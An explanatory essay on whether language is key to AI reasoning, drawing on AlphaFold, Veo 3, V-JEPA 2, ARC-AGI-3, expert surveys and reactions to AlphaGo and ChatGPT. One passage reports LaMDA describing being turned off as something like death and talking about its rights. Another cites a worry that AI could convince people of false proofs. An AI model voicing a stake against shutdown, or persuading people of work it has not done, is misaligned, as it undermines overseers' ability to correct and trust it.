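AlphaFold 2 shares some features with language models that AlexNet lacks. It uses attention and feeds its own output back through the same layers several times. It also does more than retrieve known answers, since nobody had measured most of the protein shapes it predicts. If a network with attention and a loop only had to produce new and correct results to count as reasoning, AlphaFold 2 would qualify.

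Unlike AlphaFold's predictions, the proofs show how the conclusion follows from the premises. AlphaFold gives the position of each atom and a confidence estimate, but no steps that would let a biologist see why the protein must fold that way. If OpenAI's model had only printed "false" when given Erdős's conjecture, it would have been right, but we would have learned very little about whether it could reason. Instead it produced a long series of claims, each of which had to support later ones. A slightly wrong protein shape can still be useful for designing a drug, whereas a single false step can invalidate a proof, although mathematicians can often repair it.

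The two systems also differ in range. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes from sequences. The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, and a user can ask the same model to assume the opposite of a statement and see what follows. AlphaFold may carry out equally complicated steps without printing them, but researchers would have to look inside the network to find out, whereas a written proof already provides part of the evidence.

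### Research without a clear right answer

Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, accepts that results such as the unit distance proof are highly significant. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls them an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics, but adds that several questions remain and that some mathematical results matter more than others. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort its open problems by significance, which a proof checker cannot judge.

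Gowers points out that mathematicians not only solve problems but also build theories, formulate definitions and ask interesting questions, though he expects AI to become good at these soon. Daniel Litt, another of the nine who commented on the unit distance proof, notes that AI produced its best results by trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a person chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

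The problems on those lists have clear right answers, which helps a model while it searches for a solution as well as afterwards. When a proposed counterexample fails, the model can often find out by calculating a little further, and then try something else. But a new method for training neural networks may need a long and noisy experiment to show whether it works, and a model can't calculate which findings a reader will care about. If the models' skill came largely from training on problems with checkable answers, we would expect them to do worse at these two tasks.

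A success rate of 9% would also be unacceptable in ordinary work, such as writing an analyst's reports, even though a mathematician who solved 9% of famous open problems would be among the greatest in history.

Where there is no proof to check, it matters a lot whether a model can judge its own work. A reasoner should be able to tell a good argument from a bad one, including when the argument is its own. OpenAI's Olympiad model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and Scientific American describes this as a major step toward stopping models from making things up. But Wood thinks that even in mathematics, where experts can check proofs, it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct argument.

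## Does language itself make general reasoning possible?

The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture is general-purpose, and models like it also answer questions about medicine, cooking and other people's motives, whereas AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes. Rothschild, who wrote his chapter in 2024 and lightly edited it in May 2026, observes that only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects. He thinks this is because language is compressed and abstract enough to make such reasoning feasible for a computer. He concludes that language probably helps people think as well as communicate.

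In one of his examples, Rothschild asked GPT-4 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move toward the low side and might fall off, unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. The question is easy, but the answer combines facts about tables, paper rolls and gravity. Rothschild also imagines a system that has mastered English and can keep to a topic but cannot reason. When someone asks it why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. So when he observes that language models reason, he means more than that they have learned language.

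In 2024, systems with no training on language were good at particular tasks, such as recognising faces or playing go. A network could learn to play a video game well, but it needed hundreds of hours of practice at that game, far more than a person needs.

### A stolen bicycle

Suppose that someone steals your bicycle from outside your office. You could find out from the message "your bicycle has been stolen" or from a 15-second video of the theft. The message has 28 characters, including spaces, and a computer usually stores each one in 8 bits:

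28 × 8 = 224 bits

(Rothschild gives 192.) A video of roughly the quality of a video call takes about 100 kilobytes per second:

15 × 100,000 × 8 = 12,000,000 bits

This is more than 50,000 times as much, enough to store about half of *War and Peace*. The video also shows the thief's face and how the lock broke, which the police would want to know. But if you only need to work out how to get home, almost all of it is irrelevant.

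Rothschild thinks that leaving out irrelevant detail makes prediction much easier. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can calculate a probability for every possible next token. A picture of the size AlexNet takes has 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256^150,528 possible pictures, and no network could score them one by one. He adds that the difficulty depends mainly on how much uncertainty remains once a system has learned the regularities, rather than on the number of possibilities, because nearly all of those pictures are meaningless noise. If the next word is almost certainly one of two equally likely words, predicting it takes about one bit of information, however large the vocabulary is.

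Video can even look easy by that measure, because each frame is usually almost the same as the one before. But a system that predicts pixels has to put much of its effort into details like the leaves of a tree behind the bicycle, while the thief reaching for the lock may change only a small part of the picture.

Rothschild claims that language combines compactness with the ability to describe almost anything. Compactness alone isn't enough for general reasoning. Chess notation is extremely compact, for example, but it can only describe chess. A vision network has to identify objects, people and causes before it can reason about them, whereas text already names them.

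The bicycle message is short partly because the reader already knows what bicycles, owners and thieves are. A language model has to get this knowledge from other text, and Rothschild accepts that learning a language and learning about the world are inseparable for such a model. So we can't tell from the success of language models how much of it comes from the form of language and how much from the enormous amount people have written.

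### A vocabulary as a model of the world

In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) connect language to general reasoning. A vocabulary contains thousands of distinctions that earlier generations found useful, and they are much easier to learn than to reinvent. Most children learn a system of number words that hardly anyone could invent. People without number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even when they live in a society that uses numbers.

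On this view, a network that gets good enough at predicting text has to learn about whatever produced the text. To predict the end of a recipe, for example, it helps to know what heat does to an egg. Lupyan and his co-authors conclude that a sufficiently powerful learner acquires from language a compressed model of the world as people see it. They think this applies to children as well as machines.

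They also say the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using versions of the tasks that need no words. They predict that the networks without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies and working out what others believe.

### Infants, mice and brain scans

Infants and many animals reason about objects, places and the goals of others without words. Rothschild accepts this. He thinks language isn't necessary for reasoning but makes some kinds of inference much easier.

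The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that languages are compressed because speech is slow. Different parts of the brain can exchange huge amounts of information, he says, so thoughts don't need to be compressed. Rothschild replies that the brain also has to draw conclusions from that information, and irrelevant detail makes this harder no matter how fast the information moves.

Brain scans provide stronger evidence against a central role for language. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues have identified a network of brain areas that becomes active when people hear or read sentences. According to Lupyan and his co-authors, this network does not become active when people work with numbers, interpret actions or judge what someone else is thinking, as long as the task involves no words. Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded in 2024 that language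 is mainly a tool for communication, and that it reflects the sophistication of human thought rather than giving rise to it.

But a scan of an adult shows which areas are active during a task, not how the person learned to do it. Someone who calculates without using the language network may still have needed number words to learn how as a child. Rothschild mentions research suggesting that people can recognise groups of up to three without number words, but need them to understand what it means to have exactly four or five.

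Lupyan and his co-authors point to people with limited access to language. Deaf children who have not learned a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe. Adults who lose language after a stroke often do worse on reasoning tests that contain no words, and may fail to recognise that cherries and bricks are similar in colour, but they have no marked difficulty understanding other people's beliefs. These findings suggest that language helps people learn to think about beliefs, but that they can later do so without it.

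This evidence has limits too. A stroke can damage neighbouring parts of the brain, and a child without a language also misses most of what other people could have told them. Fedorenko's findings are good evidence that adults do much of their thinking outside the language network, but Rothschild himself notes that they are compatible with his moderate claim.

### World models first

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026), an MIT cognitive scientist who has spent 25 years building computer models of human thought, argues that AI companies are wrong to start with language. In his view, intelligence begins with a world model, which a mind uses to predict what will happen and choose what to do. Mice have one without language, in brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Children have one before they speak, and language then greatly extends what they can do with it.

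His main example is a tower of blocks. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick wrote a program to predict whether people will think a tower is stable. It reconstructs the blocks in three dimensions from a picture and simulates the next few moments, as a video game does. Its predictions closely matched people's judgements, and it needed no training on whether towers fall. The same simulation could also predict whether more red or yellow blocks would land on the floor if someone bumped the table. In January 2025, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues reported that language models that can process pictures could name the colours of the blocks but did not match people's judgements of stability well.

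Tenenbaum and his colleagues then replaced the pictures with descriptions of scenes, such as one with tall stacks of red blocks near the centre of a table and short stacks at its edge. A language model translated each description into a program, which ran the simulation. The results matched people's judgements almost as well as when the people and the simulation both worked from pictures. The language model only had to translate the description, and even small models could do this reasonably well.

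A newer version builds a separate world model for each problem. In one test, people read the results of team contests such as canoe races and judged how strong each athlete was. Then they learned something unexpected, for example that one athlete had a stomach virus. A language model suggested how this might affect the race and wrote that into a program, which calculated the probabilities. The program's estimates matched people's judgements better than those of a language model alone.

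These experiments show that a separate world model can help, but the canoe system still depends on language. Its information that a stomach virus might slow someone down comes from a language model trained on text. Tenenbaum also acknowledges that researchers wrote at least part of the world model by hand in the areas where his approach works best, and that nobody has explained how a brain would build one for every situation. How closely a program matches people is a test of whether it works like a human mind, but a language model could reason differently. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues published their results almost two years ago, and the language models they tested are older.

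### Video models

Rothschild says a system with no training on language would prove him wrong if, for example, it could continue videos in a way that requires good reasoning about causes, people's behaviour and numbers. So would a game-playing system that learned new games about as fast as people do.

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested Veo 3, Google's video generator. They gave it a picture and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. Without being trained specifically for these tasks, it could outline objects, show which things float, and move a dot through a maze. The researchers call this a "chain of frames", by analogy with a chain of thought, because the video changes the picture a little at a time until it reaches the solution.

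Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes when given ten attempts at each, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. A model that succeeds on only about one attempt in seven could reach 78% this way. Veo 3 could complete analogies in which an object changed colour or size, but it did worse than guessing when the object had to be reflected or rotated. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* that Veo 3 handled short, local changes well but was weak at long chains of cause and effect and at abstract logic.

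Even a perfect score would not have refuted Rothschild, because Veo 3 learned to follow written instructions, and a language model rewrites each instruction before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They also gave the mazes to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts pictures, and it could not solve them reliably, so the video model seems to have solved the mazes itself. When they wrote the mazes as text, Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small ones but worse on larger ones. So text is not always the better medium, at least for a spatial problem.

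V-JEPA 2, from Meta, is a better test because it learned from over a million hours of video without any text. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid parts of each video and trained the network to predict what was missing. It did not have to predict the pixels. An encoder E turns the video into vectors, and a predictor P tries to make this difference small:

| P(E(x)) − E′(y) |

Here x is the video with parts missing, y is the complete video, and E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which helps prevent the network from succeeding trivially by giving every video the same vectors. Because the training compares only vectors, the network can leave out unpredictable details such as the exact position of each leaf. It therefore gets some of the abstraction that Rothschild attributes to language, but has to learn that abstraction from the video.

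The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second network to predict how the vectors change when a robot arm moves. Given a picture of the goal, the system compares possible movements and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. This is planning with a world model, without any text. But the plans were short, and for longer tasks people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages.

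V-JEPA 2 also did better than an earlier system built on a large language model at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. It scored 39.7 out of 100, compared with 27.6 for the earlier system. But researchers first had to train a small extra network on labelled actions to get these predictions from V-JEPA 2.

V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after Assran and colleagues joined it to a language model and trained the combination on millions of pictures and videos with text. This doesn't show that it couldn't reason before, since a network that has never learned words can't answer in words, just as an infant can't. Without language, it did only part of what Rothschild means by general reasoning, so it does not refute him. But it does show that a network can learn abstractions useful for planning without getting them from language.

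### Unfamiliar games

Progress on his other test has been much faster. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come with no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games contain no language and require no outside knowledge. People could solve all of them, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

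By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median person who completed them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Rothschild wrote in 2024 that no AI system could learn a new video game as quickly as people do, which is no longer true of games of this kind. But Astra is a language model, so its success supports his theory. Tenenbaum mentions that OpenAI's o1 could not play tic-tac-toe successfully in December 2024, which shows how quickly examples of such failures can go out of date.

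Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 were the colours of two mechanisms in the game, and 3 and 2 were their target lengths. Like the bicycle message, the shorthand keeps only what matters for the next moves, though it isn't English. The 99.9% came from a set-up that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes an earlier model's improvement to keeping its reasoning and shortening long conversations. Some of the difficulty was therefore remembering what the model had already worked out.

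Other programs have attempted the earlier tests in the series, which are puzzles about coloured grids, without any training on language:

- Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the first set and 7% of the harder second set.
- Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for a short set of rules that explains the examples, with the help of ready-made detectors for basic patterns. It scored about 13% on the second set.

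For comparison, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that a system built on an open language model scored about 87% on the second set and 76% on the games. The scores are not all for the same puzzles, and Frieder's system is far larger and can write and test programs. Still, the two programs without language found rules that they had not been given, so a system can do some abstract reasoning without learning from text. Both can do far less than a language model, though. Vakde trained the transformer only on coloured grids, while Case and Danger also adapted their method to find equations that describe how measurements change over time.

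### Language, scale or the task?

A modern language model differs from AlexNet in its training data, size and training task. Making a classifier larger does not make it a general reasoner. Google's ViT-22B has more than 300 times as many weights as AlexNet, but it is still trained to label pictures. Training on text alone is not enough either, since small language models wrote fluent reasoning steps that made no sense.

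The change of task from labelling to general prediction probably explains most of the difference in versatility between AlexNet and today's models. A network that chooses one of 1,000 labels can ignore anything that doesn't help it choose, whereas knowing about almost anything can help a network predict how any text or video continues. Veo 3 learned to do many things its developers had not trained it for, as language models had before it, and V-JEPA 2 learned enough from prediction to help a robot plan. Much of the difference would therefore exist even if we compared only vision systems.

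Language best explains why this general task led to broad reasoning in text first. It made the task manageable with the computers available and supplied distinctions that people had already worked out. It also gave the models a convenient way to write down intermediate results, and many examples of people doing so. The models needed scale to take advantage of all this.

It is much less certain that reasoning this broad requires language. Language models have had far more investment than video models, and much more training after the prediction stage. Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model that has not yet had that further training. V-JEPA 2 has only about a billion weights, and its accuracy was still improving as the researchers made it larger. A fair comparison would train one network on text and another on video, with the same computing power, and test both on wordless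 problems about causes, numbers and other people's goals. If the video network caught up as both grew, we would have to conclude that language makes general reasoning easier to reach but is not essential.

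## Did language models really provoke stronger reactions?

Language models reached far more people than earlier systems and changed more experts' minds, but some systems that used no words also caused shock, lawsuits and new laws. People usually assume that strong reactions to AI started with networks trained on text, as broad reasoning did, but this is only partly right. People claimed that there was someone inside the machine almost only when the system talked.

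### Cats and a front page

In June 2012 the New York Times reported that a Google network running on 16,000 processors had learned on its own to recognise cats from 10 million YouTube video images (Markoff, 2012, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*). Much of the response was amused. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *One Step Closer to a Brain*, people joked about whether the computers wondered why so many of the cats were flushing toilets.

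AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that autumn. Markoff's *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (2012) appeared on the front page in November. It quoted LeCun calling such a jump in accuracy "very rare indeed", and it already mentioned robots that might replace human workers. Google soon bought the small company Hinton had founded. Researchers and companies took the new networks very seriously, but the news was that a program named objects with fewer mistakes than its rivals, and few people outside the field had any reason to try that themselves.

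Press coverage of AI also began before chatbots. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of New York Times articles, up to 2016, and found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009. Most of it was more optimistic than pessimistic.

### "Surely, AlphaGo is creative"

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in Seoul. Google DeepMind (2026) puts the audience at more than 200 million. Google reported at the time that tens of millions had watched live streams in China and that sales of Go boards had surged in Korea. These are the company's own figures, but nobody doubts that the audience was very large.

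AlphaGo's victory caused alarm in South Korea. South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* mentions a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent who described a gloomy night when many people drank. The World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* calls the defeat a shock to the Korean public that quickly led to a government strategy. President Park Geun-hye announced about $860 million for the country's AI industry. According to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, she said Korea was "ironically lucky" to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

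AlphaGo used no language. It combined a search through possible moves with convolutional networks, which processed the board much as AlexNet, a network of the same type, processed a photograph. Yet Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought it "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities, until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative. So a system can seem to have a quality that we usually reserve for minds without producing a sentence. But Lee had spent his life learning to judge Go moves, and most viewers could not have seen for themselves what was creative about this one. A national champion's defeat on live television would also have been a shock whatever kind of program had beaten him.

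### A waiting list and a leaked conversation

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could write essays, answer questions and produce simple code. The Guardian printed an essay made from its output, with the question "Are you scared yet, human?" in the headline, and the philosopher David Chalmers thought GPT-3 showed hints of general intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the hype was "way too much". But for over a year people had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3, and most of the public never used it.

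The best-known claim that a language model was conscious came from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had signed up to test whether LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, produced discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, reported that Lemoine came to believe LaMDA was a person. It had produced text about its rights and described being turned off as something like death. His exchanges with it also changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. "I know a person when I talk to it," Lemoine told Tiku, adding that it made no difference whether the person had a brain or a billion lines of code.

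Google investigated and rejected Lemoine's claims, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later fired him, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* (2022). Before losing access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient, and nobody replied. Outside Google, almost all the prominent researchers who commented thought he was wrong, according to Kahn's *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (2022). Gary Marcus called Lemoine's claims "nonsense on stilts".

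When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her it had given her the answer she wanted, because she had never treated it like a person. This explanation weakens his own evidence, since LaMDA might equally have been giving him the answers he wanted.

Lemoine was not entirely alone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped to dismiss his claims, had written that same week of feeling "the ground shift under my feet" as he talked to LaMDA. Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and then OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested in February that large networks might be "slightly conscious". Still, Lemoine's story probably got more attention than his claim alone would have. Kahn points out that any further suspension at Google was newsworthy because the company had recently forced out two leaders of its AI ethics team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

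### A hundred million users

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, it had 100 million users within two months, which made it the fastest-growing app up to then. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had about 1.5 million users when the company dropped its waiting list in September 2022. The gap is striking because the two products came from the same company within months of each other, but user numbers don't measure awe. Threads, a social network that Meta opened in July 2023, got 100 million sign-ups in five days, and hardly anyone thought it raised questions about the mind.

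Later figures combine language models with other technologies. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, but that category includes programs that make pictures. The figure for the United States is only 28.3%.

Opinion polls are better evidence of a change in attitudes. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It had risen to 52% by August 2023, after the release of GPT-4 in March and a widely publicised open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. The question was about AI in general, so we can't tell how many of these people had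 chatbots in mind. The warnings in the news may also have worried them more than anything they had seen a chatbot do.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on AI's test scores in 2025 but overestimated how much AI would matter to the public. Epoch AI describes these forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040, so they may have assumed that others would soon share their concerns.

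### Thirteen years in one year

The clearest measure of expert opinion comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve Fᵢ(t) to these, which gives respondent i's probability that such machines exist by year t, and then averaged the curves:

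F(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ(t)

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%, so it is not the date the median respondent gave. The headline date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

GPT-3 came out between the first two surveys, but the forecast date barely changed. A separate survey from late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave 2060. The date jumped in the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

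The wording of the question shifted forecasts by about as much as they jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Both are shorter than the 2022 figure of 37 years, which combined the two wordings, so the shift seems real. Puzzlingly, expectations about particular tasks hardly changed. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date became only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later. Most of these tasks were already expected fairly soon, which left less room for change, but it looks as though the researchers revised their general picture of AI more than their views on what it would do next.

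The surveys can't compare ChatGPT's effect with AlexNet's, because the first survey took place four years after AlexNet and shortly after AlphaGo's win. An earlier poll, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, does not fill the gap. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the poll's 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that 72 came from a conference on general-purpose AI, where people were presumably more likely to expect it soon. Comparing the poll's median date of around 2040 to 2050 with the surveys' dates therefore can't show whether experts became less impressed as image recognition improved.

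AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and they do not appear to be out yet. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found a median expert date of 2050. The question was when most of the panel would agree that a certain kind of AI existed, if that happened before 2100, so the result does not mean experts had changed their minds again.

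Changed forecasts show what impressed the experts, not whether they were right. In 2023 they expected that AI would take 27 years to have an even chance of being able to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis three years later, so on mathematics, at least, the researchers had reacted too little.

### A joke and a collapsing belief

Hinton, who helped create AlexNet, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. He told reporters he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether such systems would become more intelligent than people, according to Fortune (2023). He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away, but now thought five to 20 years was more likely.

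One of Hinton's reasons was that PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke he had made up was funny. For years he had told people that this would take a long time. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he says that explaining jokes had always been his criterion for whether such systems really understand, because "you have to understand quite a lot" to do it. He was therefore impressed by what the model could explain, and fluent prose alone would not have passed his test. But only a system with language can take this test, so although AlexNet might have had some grasp of what makes a photograph funny, it would have had no way to show it.

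Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports a second reason. People pass on what they know in sentences, which Hinton compares to exchanging bytes, while copies of a network can share gigabytes. This advantage doesn't depend on language, since copies of AlexNet could also have shared what they had learned by combining changes to their weights. Hinton had known for decades how such networks worked, but it apparently took a capable language model to make him see this sharing as a danger.

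Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long argued that real thinking was far beyond the AI of his day. In June 2022 he called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague had asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that.

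A year later, he said in an interview that his "whole intellectual edifice" was collapsing and that he thought about it practically every day. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, he felt there was something that deserved the word "I". He also gave reasons that didn't depend on that feeling. The systems knew far more than he did and worked far faster. He was also surprised that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, though the signals are one-way only within a single forward pass.

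Hofstadter's reversal was less sudden than it looked. He listed chess, Go and translation among the earlier shocks, and Melanie Mitchell has described a 2014 meeting at Google at which he told the engineers that he was terrified. One thing that had upset him was a program that composed convincing music in the style of Chopin. Although the models' abilities alarmed him, he found their statements about consciousness empty. In a later letter, which Marcus published in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he answered a reader who thought that chatbots had become conscious. He had received dozens of such emails, and the chatbot passages in them struck him as glib echoes of science fiction.

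### Alarm about cameras, cars and fakes

Systems that work with images have caused plenty of alarm, and often more legal action than chatbots did in their early years. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and other cities followed. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its use of face recognition in Illinois. In 2019 California passed laws against some deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or recordings of people. Arizona suspended Uber's tests of self-driving cars in 2018 after one killed a pedestrian. In January 2023 artists sued the makers of several image generators for training on their work without permission.

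These people objected to surveillance, deception, injury and the loss of their livelihoods. None of these objections depends on whether a camera understands what it sees. Someone who thinks face recognition is simple pattern matching can still want to ban it, perhaps even more if the matches are unreliable. Lemoine, by contrast, worried about harm to LaMDA itself, and nobody seems to have campaigned in a comparable way for an image classifier. Hinton instead fears a machine that outsmarts people, which would be dangerous even if it felt nothing.

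### Language, or everything that came with it?

Language models differed from earlier systems in several ways at once. They were more capable and could do more kinds of things, and anyone could try ChatGPT for free. They also came later, when a decade of progress in vision and games had prepared people to take AI seriously. Comparing several systems helps to separate these causes:

| System | Use of language | Range | Who could try it | Typical reaction |
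| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Fixed labels | One task | Mainly specialists | Excitement and investment in the field |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | None | One game | Invited opponents | Public shock, above all in South Korea |
| Google Translate with neural networks, 2016 | Translation | One task | Anyone | Admiration, little alarm |
| Google Duplex, 2018 | Phone calls | Simple bookings | At first, nobody outside Google | Complaints about deception |
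| GPT-3, 2020 | Written text | Many tasks | People on a waiting list | Excitement among those who followed AI |
| LaMDA, 2022 | Conversation | Many tasks | Mainly Google staff | One engineer's claim of sentience |
| Image generators, 2022 | Written requests | Pictures | Anyone | Lawsuits, fear for artists' work |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Conversation | Many tasks | Anyone | Mass use, rising concern |

Comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT suggests that much of the size of the reaction came from access. Both produced fluent text, and the original ChatGPT ran on an improved relative of GPT-3, but only ChatGPT was free, open to everyone and easy to talk to. It was also better at following instructions, so access was not the only change. AlphaGo shows that a system without language can also reach a huge audience if people can watch it beat someone they admire.

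The belief that someone is there follows a different pattern, since neither great ability nor mass release can explain the reactions to LaMDA, ELIZA and Duplex. LaMDA was closed to the public and weaker than later models, yet an engineer who knew how such systems worked came to believe that someone was there. Kahn mentions that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, also convinced some people that it was a person. Duplex could do little more than make bookings, but people complained that its "hmm" and "um" made it sound human. The image generators of 2022 were impressive and easy to try, and people accused them of theft but hardly ever thought they were conscious.

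Conversation seems to explain the stronger reactions better than skill with language does. Google Translate had hundreds of millions of users and handled language much better than ELIZA, but few people took it for a person. It translates the user's own sentences, whereas LaMDA answered questions and referred to itself as "I". Conversation also lets a system make claims that no image classifier could make, such as that it is afraid of being turned off, and people may be responding to those claims as much as to the way it talks.

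All of this evidence comes from a few cases, some of which became famous because they were unusual. To find out how much language contributed to changing the experts' minds, we would need a system that reasons as broadly as GPT-4 but can't converse, and nobody has built one.

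## Is fluent language good evidence of a mind?

After talking to a machine, Lemoine and others came to believe there was someone inside it. Whether conversation gave them a good reason depends on what we mean by a mind. A system might reason, getting from premises to conclusions by a general method. It might understand what its words mean. It might be conscious, which philosophers usually take to mean that there is something it is like to be that system, as there presumably is for a bat. It might have moral status, so that we could wrong it by treating it badly. Conversation could be good evidence for one of these and poor evidence for another, and most well-known arguments concern only one or two of them.

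### An answer to whatever anyone asks

René Descartes proposed language as a test for minds in 1637. He could imagine a machine that cried out in pain when someone touched it in a certain place. But he thought no machine could give an "appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence" (in the translation Millière and Buckner quote), though even the dullest people can. He argued that a machine needs a separate part for each thing it does, whereas reason works in any situation. He thought nobody could fit enough parts into one machine to cover everything people might say.

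In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game, now called the Turing test, in which a person and a machine each try to convince a judge through typed messages that they are human. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague, and preferred to ask whether a machine could do well at this game. He also pointed out that we can't observe other people's thoughts either, but follow the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

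In one of Turing's imagined conversations, a judge asks a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well in Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The judge suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the judge points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

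Turing's test seemed harder to fake than labelling pictures because the judge chooses each question after reading the last answer, and can keep pressing wherever an answer seems weak. AlexNet always faced the same question, and its makers knew all 1,000 possible answers in advance. Shevlin (2025) writes in *Behaviourism's Revenge* that many researchers assumed fluent language would be the last thing machines achieved, because it would need everything that people and clever animals know from perceiving and acting in the world. Anyone who assumed this had good reason to be shocked by a fluent machine, since it would presumably have all that knowledge too. But language models became fluent by learning from text, so fluency turned out not to need all of it.

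### Five minutes of small talk

For decades machines did badly at Turing's game. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which chatbots tried to fool expert judges, ran for about thirty years from 1991. Its organisers never awarded the grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

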